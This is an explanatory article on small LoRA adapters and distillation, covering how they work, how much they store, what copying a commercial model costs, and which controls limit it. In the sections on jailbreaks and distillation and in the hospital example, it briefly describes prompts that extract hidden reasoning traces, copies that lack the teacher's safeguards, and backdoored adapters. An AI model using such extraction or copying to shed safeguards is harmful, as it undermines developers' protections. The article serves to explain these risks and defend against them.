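# Copying AI model behaviour with small adapters, and the controls against it

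## What adapters are and what it means to copy a model's behaviour

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a much larger AI model behaves, without altering the model itself. People make adapters by training them on examples, often a few thousand questions paired with the answers they want. Some adapters specialise a model for one job, such as turning plain questions into database queries. Others make it behave like a different model by training on that model's answers. This copying matters to the companies whose models supply the answers, the websites where people share adapters, and the organisations that install them.

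### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A language model stored on a disk is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, combines them with the weights, and gets a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to the text in its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, stress that this is very different from a database. The weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training text, and producing an answer from them usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Some works leave such a strong trace in the weights that a user can extract them almost word for word, but most of what a model can do isn't stored as separate entries that someone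 could look up and copy.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each specialised version is as large as the original. *LoRA* (2021), a Microsoft paper by Hu, Shen and colleagues, uses the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Each fully fine-tuned version of GPT-3 would need another file of about 350 gigabytes. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on fitting language models to industrial 3D printing, describes retraining on this scale for each new application as infeasible. This is true for most users, but not for the large laboratories.

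An outsider needs access to a model's weights to fine-tune it. Some developers publish the weights, and anybody with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a product on a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Michigan Public, 2026). Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell customers the ability to send prompts and receive responses. Such a service hides the weights, the training data, the model's internal activity and often the probabilities behind each token, according to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026). Someone who wants to copy a commercial model therefore tends to need both kinds of access, to collect answers from the hidden model and to train a downloadable one on them.

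### How an adapter attaches to a model

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. LoRA freezes the base model's weights and trains only a much smaller set of new weights, which it places alongside some of the base model's tables of weights. When the model runs, the adapter adds a correction to the usual result from each of those tables. The correction is zero at the start of training, so the adapted model initially matches the base model exactly and moves away from it as training goes on. The adapter file is small because LoRA writes each correction as the product of two thin tables of numbers.

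For GPT-3, using an adapter cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

An adapter only adds to what the base model computes, so an operator can remove it. A server can hold one base model in memory and swap adapters to suit the task. The operator can also merge an adapter by adding its corrections to the base weights and saving the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting the same numbers restores the base model. Merging is awkward when one server handles many customers, because a model merged with one adapter cannot easily answer requests meant for another in the same batch. Merging also affects oversight, because the product no longer contains a separate adapter file to inspect or compare with a record.

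The word "adapter" now covers LoRA, but Hu and colleagues used it for an older design, which adds layers that cannot be merged into the model's existing weights. In their test on a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, those layers slowed the processing of single short requests by 20 to 30 per cent.

An adapter is useless without its base model, but people who have that model can easily share adapters for it. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes a growing number of ready-made LoRA adapters on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Users can also combine adapters, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that mix several so that the result carries over to further tasks.

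### From cloned drivers to distilled models

Behavioural cloning means training a model to reproduce behaviour from observed examples, without access to whatever produced them. The idea comes from vehicle control and robotics, where it is part of a wider field called learning from demonstration. *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* (Calinon, 2019) defines this field as transferring new skills to a machine through demonstrations from a user.

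One early system, ALVINN, was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on simulated pictures of roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version by Pomerleau that learned to predict a human driver's steering direction from camera images. After about five minutes of training, with the person driving at 4 miles an hour, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles an hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training. A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane and so never demonstrates how to return to it. Pomerleau created the missing examples by shifting each camera image sideways to 14 other positions and correcting the steering direction to match.

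The method got its name later, and Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits the name to Donald Michie, writing in 1993. The method is useful, Bratko explains, because skilled operators can often demonstrate what they cannot fully describe. Bratko asked eight students to learn to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. Two who succeeded then tried to write their skill down as a program, but after about a week none of their versions could complete the task. One of the two later gave a learning program ten seconds from each of two recordings of his own control, and obtained several controllers that worked. The one Bratko examined closely reversed its push about five times as often as the student had, a difference that would have been missed by checking only whether the pole stayed up.

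*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a larger trial in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, producing about 90,000 recorded control events. A learning program used these records to build an autopilot for each pilot. The autopilots flew very smoothly because the program had removed many of the pilots' slips, but they could fail entirely in situations that the recorded flights didn't cover.

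With language models, the demonstrator is usually another model. Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Hasan used a simple form of it with models from two downloadable families, Qwen and Llama, sending prompts to the teacher, keeping the responses, and training a LoRA adapter on a frozen student to give those responses higher probability. Because this procedure uses only prompts and responses, it is behavioural cloning in the strict sense. A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. An outsider can use only what the service returns, which is the final answer and sometimes a reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer.

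Because a model's wording varies from one run to the next, Hasan asks how closely the student's observable behaviour approaches the teacher's over a stated range of prompts, rather than whether the student repeats the teacher exactly. The range matters here for the same reason it mattered to Pomerleau. A student trained only on the teacher's answers about contract law has seen no example of how the teacher turns down a dangerous request, so it will probably respond to one much as its base model would. The Frontier Model Forum's main safety worry is that a copier can reproduce a teacher's capabilities without its safeguards in this way.

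### Weight theft and jailbreaks

Stealing a model means taking its weight files, for instance by breaking into a server. The thief then has the complete original and does not need to train anything. Distillation does not transfer these files, and LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that it cannot copy a model's software code either. Better server security will stop some thieves, but it will not stop a customer from saving the model's answers.

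Jailbreaking uses prompts to trick a model into giving an answer that its developer meant it to refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the same model as before. Copiers sometimes trick models with prompts too. The Frontier Model Forum describes prompts worded to draw out reasoning traces that a service normally obscures. The copying happens afterwards, when someone trains a student model on the traces.

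### Permitted and unpermitted distillation

Most distillation is lawful and routine. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run or fit on a phone, and some open licences let anyone do the same with a published model. Even the parties most alarmed by unauthorised copying accept this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models, calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". A joint advisory (2026) from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, on large-scale copying by Chinese companies also describes the technique as legitimate and useful. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said it "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

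Whether distillation is permitted usually depends on whether the provider's terms of use forbid training on its answers. It is uncertain how well such terms would hold up in court, so an unauthorised copy is not necessarily unlawful. Henderson and Lemley (2025) see compelling reasons for many restrictions in AI companies' terms to be unenforceable, and think that those which limit competition would be the least likely to hold up. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government is inconsistent because it defends American companies' training on copyrighted text as fair use, yet condemns Chinese companies for training on the output of American models.

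### Three cases and the points where controls act

A small team might want its own model, for private use, that drafts replies to insurance claims the way a commercial model does. It collects a few thousand of the commercial model's answers through an ordinary account, uses them to train an adapter on a downloaded base model, and keeps the adapter file to itself. Hasan used 5,000 prompts in total for training and testing, so research has already worked at about this scale. The team's requests need not look unusual. Anthropic acknowledges that a single prompt from a copying campaign may seem harmless, and that the pattern appears only when variations of it arrive in the tens of thousands.

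A company collecting answers on an industrial scale wants something broader, such as general skill in coding or reasoning for a model it plans to sell. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three laboratories it accused. A company with that much material may well retrain all the weights of its own model instead of using an adapter. The volume of its requests makes it easier to notice than the small team, but detection is still difficult. In the Michigan Public report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

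In the remaining case, the danger is to the adapter's user. A hospital finds an adapter on a sharing site that summarises patient notes well, and installs it without knowing who made it. Whether or not the adapter copies a commercial model, the hospital needs to know if it does anything besides summarise notes. It could contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, and nobody can tell what an adapter is for by reading its numbers. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* reports that the US agency treats training data, models and third-party services as links in a supply chain, each of which can introduce risks.

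A single chain of steps connects these cases. Somebody puts questions to a teacher, somebody trains a student on the answers, somebody shares the result, and somebody uses it. Usage limits restrict the questions by capping how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given time. A signed registry applies when an adapter is shared. It records who vouches for the adapter and which base model it belongs to, so that a site or a user can check the file against the record. Source review takes place between sharing and use. An organisation finds out who made the adapter, from what data and how, and tests it before installing it.

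A provider can also change what each answer reveals, and an owner who suspects copying can look for traces of the teacher in a model after its release. The training step is harder to control because it happens on machines that the copier owns or rents, where neither the teacher's owner nor the sharing site can see it. The small team shares nothing, so its adapter will never reach a registry or an outside reviewer, and only controls on questions and answers can hinder it. Those controls don't affect the hospital, whose adapter may have been built without using any commercial service.

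## How a small adapter works and how much it can hold

The tables of weights that LoRA corrects are matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The corrected matrix is:

W' = W + γBA

W is a matrix from the base model, with d_in columns, one for each input number, and d_out rows, one for each output number. W' is the matrix that replaces it in the adapted model. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. γ is a fixed number that sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, where α is a constant that the trainer chooses. This reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

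At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The adapter uses the row to measure how strongly one pattern is present in the incoming numbers, then adds the column, scaled by that strength, to the outgoing numbers. A rank-16 adapter has 16 of these pairs for each matrix, so it can respond to 16 independent patterns at that point in the model.

### One training step

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the correction is zero at first. Suppose a training example pairs an insurance customer's question with the reply that the trainer wants. The computer runs both through the model. At each adapted matrix, it multiplies the incoming list x by W, separately multiplies x by A, then by B and γ, and adds the two results: h = Wx + γB(Ax). At the end, the model gives a probability to each token of the wanted reply. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is high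 when those probabilities are low.

The computer then works backwards from the loss. For each adapted matrix, it finds g, a list showing how the loss would change if each number in h rose slightly. It uses g to calculate a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, for each part of the adapter. The gradient for B is γg(Ax)ᵀ and the gradient for A is γBᵀgxᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The computer then moves A and B slightly in the opposite direction and leaves W unchanged. Full fine-tuning also needs a gradient for W. Skipping that calculation saves almost a third of the arithmetic, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

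An adapter with two inputs, two outputs and rank 1 is small enough to work through by hand. Let γ = 1, x = (2, 1), A = (0.5, −0.5) and B = (0, 0). Then Ax is 0.5, but the correction is zero because B is zero. If g = (−1, 0), raising the first output would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, B becomes (0.05, 0), and the same input now gets a correction of (0.025, 0). An input of (1, 1) still gets no correction, because its Ax is zero. A does not change in this first step, because its gradient is multiplied by B, which was zero. From the second step onwards both change, and changes to A matter more as B grows.

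### From one matrix to a file

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78 per cent of the original. A rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) weights where the full matrix has d_in × d_out, so at a given rank the percentage is lower for larger matrices.

The size of an adapter for a whole model is the sum of this count over every matrix it corrects. For Qwen2.5-7B, a downloadable model with 7.6 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million adapter weights at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the adapter files are about 5 and 162 megabytes, compared with roughly 15 gigabytes for the model. The choice of matrices matters as much as the rank. Hu and colleagues kept their GPT-3 adapter small by using rank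 4 and correcting only two of the matrices in each layer.

### Measuring capacity in bits

File size doesn't show directly how much behaviour an adapter can hold. To work that out, researchers measure both the training data and the adapter in bits of information. If a model gives a token the probability p, the token's size under that model is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The size of a dataset D is the sum over all its tokens, known as its negative log-likelihood:

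bits(D) = −Σ log₂ p(token | the tokens before it)

The probabilities come from the base model, so the same dataset can take more bits with one base model than with another. Text that the model already predicts well takes few bits. If a reply to an insurance customer is 100 tokens long, and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole reply takes about 15 bits. A random eight-digit policy number takes nearly 27 bits, because no model can do better than guess.

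This sum overstates what an adapter has to learn. Once the adapter has learned the house style from the first few hundred replies, the later ones take fewer bits to learn. Thinking Machines Lab suggests adding up the loss during the first pass through the data, and notes that typical datasets come to around 1 bit per token. Even that is an upper limit, because it counts the bits needed to memorise every example, and a general pattern takes fewer bits than the examples that show it.

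Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) uses the same measure to choose a rank. Engram trains models for individual users, so it wants to keep adapters small. It derived a formula for how many bits a single adapter can learn at each rank. Theory cannot predict how a full model with many layers will behave, so the company also generated artificial datasets of a known size under the base model and trained adapters on them. In one run, a rank-6 adapter attached to one part of a model stored 6.67 kilobytes of a 6.75-kilobyte dataset, or 98.8 per cent, after about 4,000 steps. Engram reports that its predictions also hold for real datasets, and that adapters store less per weight as the rank rises.

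Some fall is unavoidable at very high ranks. At rank 4,096, A and B for the matrix above would have 33.6 million weights between them, twice W's 16.8 million, but their product could express no more than W could. At rank 16, this redundancy affects only about 0.2 per cent of the adapter's weights.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found the opposite trend at low ranks in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such data has no pattern, so an adapter can predict it only by storing it. On a very small model, rank-1 adapters stored 2.39 bits per weight, rank-16 adapters stored 3.40, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. The rank-1 figure was still rising by 6 or 7 per cent with each doubling of the training time, faster than the rank-16 figure, so longer training might narrow the difference. The experiments also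 used different models from Engram's, and neither source shows which trend holds at the ranks most people use.

Two bits per weight is a reasonable planning estimate of how much an adapter can store. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, but Tan and colleagues measured only 0.7 to 1.3 on Pythia, an older model family, after fairly short training. The table applies the 2-bit figure to several adapters that correct all the main matrices.

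| Base model and rank | Adapter weights | File at 16 bits per weight | Capacity at 2 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 5 million bits |
| Typical 7-billion-weight model, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 MB | 80 million bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rank 32 | 81 million | 162 MB | 162 million bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256 | 700 million | 1.4 GB | 1.4 billion bits |

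If the small insurance team collects 5,000 replies of 300 tokens each, it has 1.5 million tokens. At about 1 bit per token, that is about 1.5 million bits. An adapter that stores 2 bits per weight would need 750,000 weights to memorise every reply, and even a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has enough.

Writing clinical notes takes more capacity. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, trained adapters to write up medical consultations, using 25,000 examples. Only the adapters of ranks 1 and 4 did clearly worse than the rest. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, they would hold 25 million bits by the same arithmetic, which would require 12.5 million weights, or a rank of about 5. That is close to what Baseten saw, but the agreement depends on the assumed length.

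For the industrial copier, sixteen million exchanges of 500 tokens each would come to 8 billion bits and need about 4 billion weights, nearly six times as many as the rank-256 adapter in the table has. Such a company has good reason to retrain the whole model, unless it only wants the general patterns in the data.

### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

An adapter with enough room may still train poorly. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by comparing full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It trained them on two datasets, one consisting mostly of instructions and answers and the other of worked reasoning. The lab tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step, for every rank because a poor choice could make a good method look bad. It compared the methods by their loss rather than by scores on a particular test.

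High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same pace. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. They kept learning after that point, but each further example helped them less. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so someone who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that adapters don't work.

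Adapters also did worse when each training step averaged over a large batch of examples, and raising the rank did not help. The study's tentative explanation is that the product BA is harder to optimise than a single full matrix. Both methods gave their best results with small batches, so this may not matter much in practice.

The choice of which layers to adapt had a large effect. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately and contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention layers, and many later users did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the MLP layers alone did about as well as adapters on all layers, while those on attention layers alone did clearly worse. The number of weights does not explain the difference, because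 on Llama-3.1-8B an attention adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an MLP adapter with 240 million. One possible reason for the gap is that, early in training, the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how the model's predictions change. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap when they measured storage alone, with MLP adapters holding about 1.5 times as many bits as attention adapters of nearly the same size.

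Earlier results were less favourable to LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics with ranks of 16, 64 and 256. In one set of experiments, they trained the model on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code and then asked it to write short programs. Full fine-tuning reached 26.3 per cent correct and the best adapter 22.4 per cent, which full fine-tuning had nearly reached after 4 billion tokens. By the 2-bit estimate, 20 billion tokens is more than ten times what even a rank-256 adapter can hold, so this result is also what one would expect from the later study.

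Biderman and colleagues' other programming experiment is harder to explain, because its roughly 73 million tokens of questions and answers should just fit in a rank-16 adapter. Yet they measured 35.8 per cent correct at rank 16 and 41.7 per cent at rank 64, against 49.7 per cent for full fine-tuning. Only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, though in mathematics rank 64 nearly did. Thinking Machines Lab measured loss, whereas this test ran the finished programs, and a small difference in loss may come with a larger difference in how often the code works. An adapter for programming therefore probably needs a higher rank than the bit count suggests.

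### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

The training described so far is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the checker only marks each answer right or wrong, it supplies at most 1 bit of information per answer, however long the answer is.

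Thinking Machines Lab found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in its reinforcement-learning tests, and attributed this to how little information the scores supply. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, the scores could supply no more than about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, repeats the advice that low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning.

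Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink below rank 1, which still means millions of weights in a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made a much smaller adapter ("parameters" means weights). They kept the main directions of each base matrix and some random matrices fixed, and trained only a few numbers that control how to mix them. Every adapted matrix in the model can share the same few numbers. Using reinforcement learning, they trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on a test of school-level word problems. With 120 numbers, it reached 95 per cent.

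Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers, did much worse with adapters of the same size. It reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked answer mixes what matters for solving the problem with incidental choices of wording, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce both. Repeated scoring separates the two, because wording unrelated to success tends to average out. This limits how far the 13-number result applies to copying, since a copier who trains on a teacher's answers is using supervised fine-tuning and needs the larger adapter.

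A 26-byte file is too small to contain school mathematics. Morris and colleagues think the base model already had the necessary knowledge, and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making it write out longer workings. Their tables support this. The untrained model scored 88 per cent on the same kind of problem in a different test set-up, so some of the 15-point gain may have come from answering in the expected form. Form does not explain the whole gain, though, because training 13 numbers also raised the average score on six mathematics tests, most of them much harder, from 40 to 50 per cent. Full fine-tuning reached 55. All the tests were in mathematics, and the method may do less well in other subjects.

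### What the base model has to supply

An adapter can easily hold a tone of voice, a fixed format, or a habit of showing working, provided that the base model can already produce them. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes drawing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. It found that when a model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can often draw out much of its best performance. A narrow specialism such as summarising patient notes needs more capacity but still fits in an ordinary adapter.

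An adapter can also store new facts, but they take up as much of its capacity as the information they contain. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 10 megabytes of data that cannot be compressed, according to Tan and colleagues. To see whether ordinary training uses this capacity for private details, they hid made-up eight-digit identifiers among the training examples for a small adapter. Supervised fine-tuning stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an identifier that appeared once, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model never guessed a correct identifier and so was never rewarded for one. A hospital that shares an adapter trained on its patients' notes could therefore be sharing parts of the notes.

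However, an adapter can store a lot of information without making the model capable. Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to a model with random weights, which could do nothing useful. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the model's output, the adapters stored at least as much as they did on a properly trained model. A copier with a weak base model might end up with an adapter that holds many of the teacher's answers but handles new questions badly. Reinforcement learning cannot easily fix this, because a model that never produces a right answer gets no useful signal from the scores.

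The choice of base model therefore affects how small a useful adapter can be. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same level, perhaps because Qwen's original training included similar problems. A limit on adapter file size would catch some large adapters that store many facts, but would miss a tiny one that draws out an ability a strong base model already has.

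The base model also affects performance on tasks the adapter wasn't trained for. After fine-tuning on programming questions, Llama-2-7B did worse on unrelated tests of common sense and science, a loss that researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured an average score of 50.9 per cent with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4 per cent after full fine-tuning. The adapter may have forgotten less partly because it learned less, but *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found less forgetting with adapters even when both methods had learned the task equally well. High learning rates could reverse this advantage. Keeping the base model's other skills is usually welcome in a specialist tool, but it is also one more reason why training on a narrow set of a teacher's answers copies the teacher only in that narrow area.

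## What it costs to train a copy or a specialist

A copier pays for the teacher's answers, for machine time to train on them, for selecting and checking the data, and for runs that fail. Written as a sum, the cost is:

C = Q(t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + h × m + S + F

Q is the number of answers the copier buys. An average question has t_in tokens and an average answer has t_out, and the teacher's owner charges p_in per question token and p_out per answer token. The final training run takes h hours on a machine that rents for m an hour. S is the cost of selecting and checking data, and F is the cost of trial runs and failures. If only a share k of the answers passes the checks, a copier who wants n usable answers has to buy n/k.

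### Why training fits on one card

Language models usually train on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once but have limited memory. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than the weights alone, because the computer also stores a gradient and optimiser state for every weight. Optimiser state is a set of running averages of past gradients that help set the next change. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the total for a model with 65 billion weights at more than 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per weight. That is consistent with 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages.

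With an adapter, the base weights stay frozen, so the computer doesn't store gradients or optimiser state for them. It still has to hold the weights, which would take 130 gigabytes for this model at 2 bytes each. QLoRA, a method from Dettmers and colleagues, compresses them to about 4 bits each. It splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and rounds the result to one of 16 allowed values. These values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. If the largest absolute value in a block is 0.8, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.25, which rounds to 0.246. Multiplying by 0.8 then restores the weight as 0.197.

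During training, the computer unpacks each matrix to 16 bits when it is needed, while the adapter stays at 16 bits throughout. This brought the 65-billion-weight model under 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional graphics card. A smaller adapter would save little more memory, since in a 7-billion-weight example the adapter took up 26 megabytes and the compressed base model 5,048.

Recent measurements show a similar saving on smaller models. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that training an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B took 19.1 gigabytes of memory with ordinary LoRA and 10.0 with QLoRA, with accuracy of 89.0 and 88.8 per cent respectively. At 14 billion weights, the uncompressed model alone was too big for a 24-gigabyte consumer card, but training with QLoRA needed only 12.4 gigabytes in total. Loading a model can take more space than training it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight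 model that occupies about 18 gigabytes once compressed, but briefly needs about 80 gigabytes of disk and ordinary memory while it is being compressed.

### A budget for 5,000 answers

Suppose the small insurance team wants 5,000 usable replies from Claude Opus 5.5 and expects to reject one in five, so it buys 6,250. Each question is 500 tokens long, including the customer's letter, and each reply is 300. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed this model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the replies cost $50, or $25 if the team accepts slower batch processing.

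The student is an open model with 30 billion weights. Training it on 5,000 examples of 800 tokens each, three times over, uses 12 million tokens. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates the number of training operations as 6 × weights × tokens, which is about 2.2 × 10^18 for this run. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, would take 3 hours at 2 × 10^14 operations a second, about a fifth of its maximum speed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour for mid-October, so the run costs about $11.

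Prices for hosted training suggest that this estimate is about right. According to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), Thinking Machines Lab's training service charges $0.44 per million tokens for an 8-billion-weight model and, for small models, costs two to four times as much as renting a machine. At that price, twelve million tokens would cost about $5, while the same arithmetic as above gives about $3 for the machine alone.

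Software can reject duplicate or badly formatted replies at almost no cost, but somebody who knows insurance should read a sample. Reading 300 replies at two minutes each takes 10 hours, which costs $400 at an assumed wage of $40 an hour.

*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) describes training an adapter for a mathematics competition and reports the failed runs, which few projects do. The first run lasted 1,000 steps, but the student's loss on unseen examples was lowest at step 200 and had more than doubled by the end, because the student was memorising its training data. The project then did five more runs of 200 steps, each with a different random starting point. The six runs took 2,000 steps in total, ten times what one good adapter needed. At the same ratio, the insurance team would spend another 27 hours on trial runs.

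| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers | 3.1 million input tokens at $4 and 1.9 million output tokens at $20 per million | $50 |
| Final training run | 3 hours at $3.53 | $11 |
| Checking a sample | 10 hours at $40 | $400 |
| Trial and failed runs | 27 hours at $3.53 | $95 |
| Total | | $556 |

Most of this budget pays for a person's time. Doubling the teacher's price would add only $50, so a provider is unlikely to deter a small-scale copier by charging more. A team that skipped the reading would spend $156 and know less about what its model had learned.

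### How the bill changes as the copy gets broader

A broader copy needs more answers, and longer ones if it is to learn reasoning. The next table compares the cost of answers from Opus 5.5 and from a much cheaper teacher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Yotta Labs (2026) gives DeepSeek's off-peak prices as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. As before, questions have 500 tokens, the copier rejects one answer in five, and the student has 30 billion weights and trains on the data three times.

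| Answers bought | Opus 5.5 as teacher | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as teacher | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 replies of 300 tokens | $50 | $2 | $11 |
| 250,000 worked answers of 2,000 tokens | $10,500 | $320 | $1,320 |
| 16 million answers of 500 tokens | $192,000 | $6,000 | $33,900 |

With an expensive teacher, the answers soon become the largest cost. Their cost grows with every token, whereas the cost of reading grows mainly with the number of subjects. Sampling 300 answers in each of ten subjects would cost $4,000, less than half the teacher's bill in the second row. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, which counts arithmetic instead of money, similarly finds that the size of the teacher and of the dataset determines most of the cost, and that training the student adds relatively little. With a cheap teacher, though, training costs several times as much as the answers.

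Trial runs can change either pattern. If a copier repeated the largest run as many times as the insurance team repeats its small one, the extra runs would cost about $305,000, more than the Opus answers cost, so it makes sense to find good settings on a small sample first. Retraining the whole model, the more likely choice at this scale, would take 360 gigabytes of memory at 12 bytes per weight, which requires at least five 80-gigabyte H100s working together.

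EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of using a model fell 39 per cent from October to November, while GPU rents rose. The average is weighted by use, so some of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models. One-year H100 contracts had already risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If both trends continue, training will make up a larger share of the total cost.

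### What published projects spent

The best-known early example is Alpaca, which a Stanford team released in March 2023. The team bought 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for under $500, then retrained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on them for under $100. The project reportedly cost less than $600, most of it for the answers.

Two months later, Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train a 65-billion-weight chatbot in 24 hours on one 48-gigabyte card. The *Cloud GPU Rental* index lists such a card for as little as $0.33 an hour in December 2026, or about $8 for the day. GPT-4 judged the chatbot's answers to one set of questions and gave it 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score, though the researchers warn that such tests are not trustworthy. They also found that a dataset of 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than one of 450,000, so careful selection can save much of the money spent on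 answers and training.

Long prompts can make even a cheap teacher expensive. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) used an open OpenAI model, priced the same per token as DeepSeek's, to write conversations in which an assistant operates software tools. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, including rejected attempts, or $75 for 5,000. That is more than the insurance team pays for its Opus replies, because every request contained long descriptions of the available tools. At GPT-4's prices, which were about 13 times higher, the bill would have been around $1,000.

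Selecting examples can also take longer than training on them. *TuneShift-KD* (2026) transferred a specialism in school mathematics from one fine-tuned model to another for about $14 of machine time. Training took half an hour, while generating and filtering the examples took more than two hours. The filter discarded about 80 per cent of the examples and left 250 for training.

A set of teacher answers can cost very little. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (November 2026), Sun, Li and colleagues set out to train a small model to diagnose faults in a motor-driven hinge. They gave eleven teacher models simulated test records with the correct diagnoses and asked them to explain the evidence. The explanations cost about 115 yuan (roughly $16), and about 5,300 passed automatic checks. The team then trained a separate rank-32 adapter on each teacher's explanations,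 using a 3-billion-weight Qwen model as the student.

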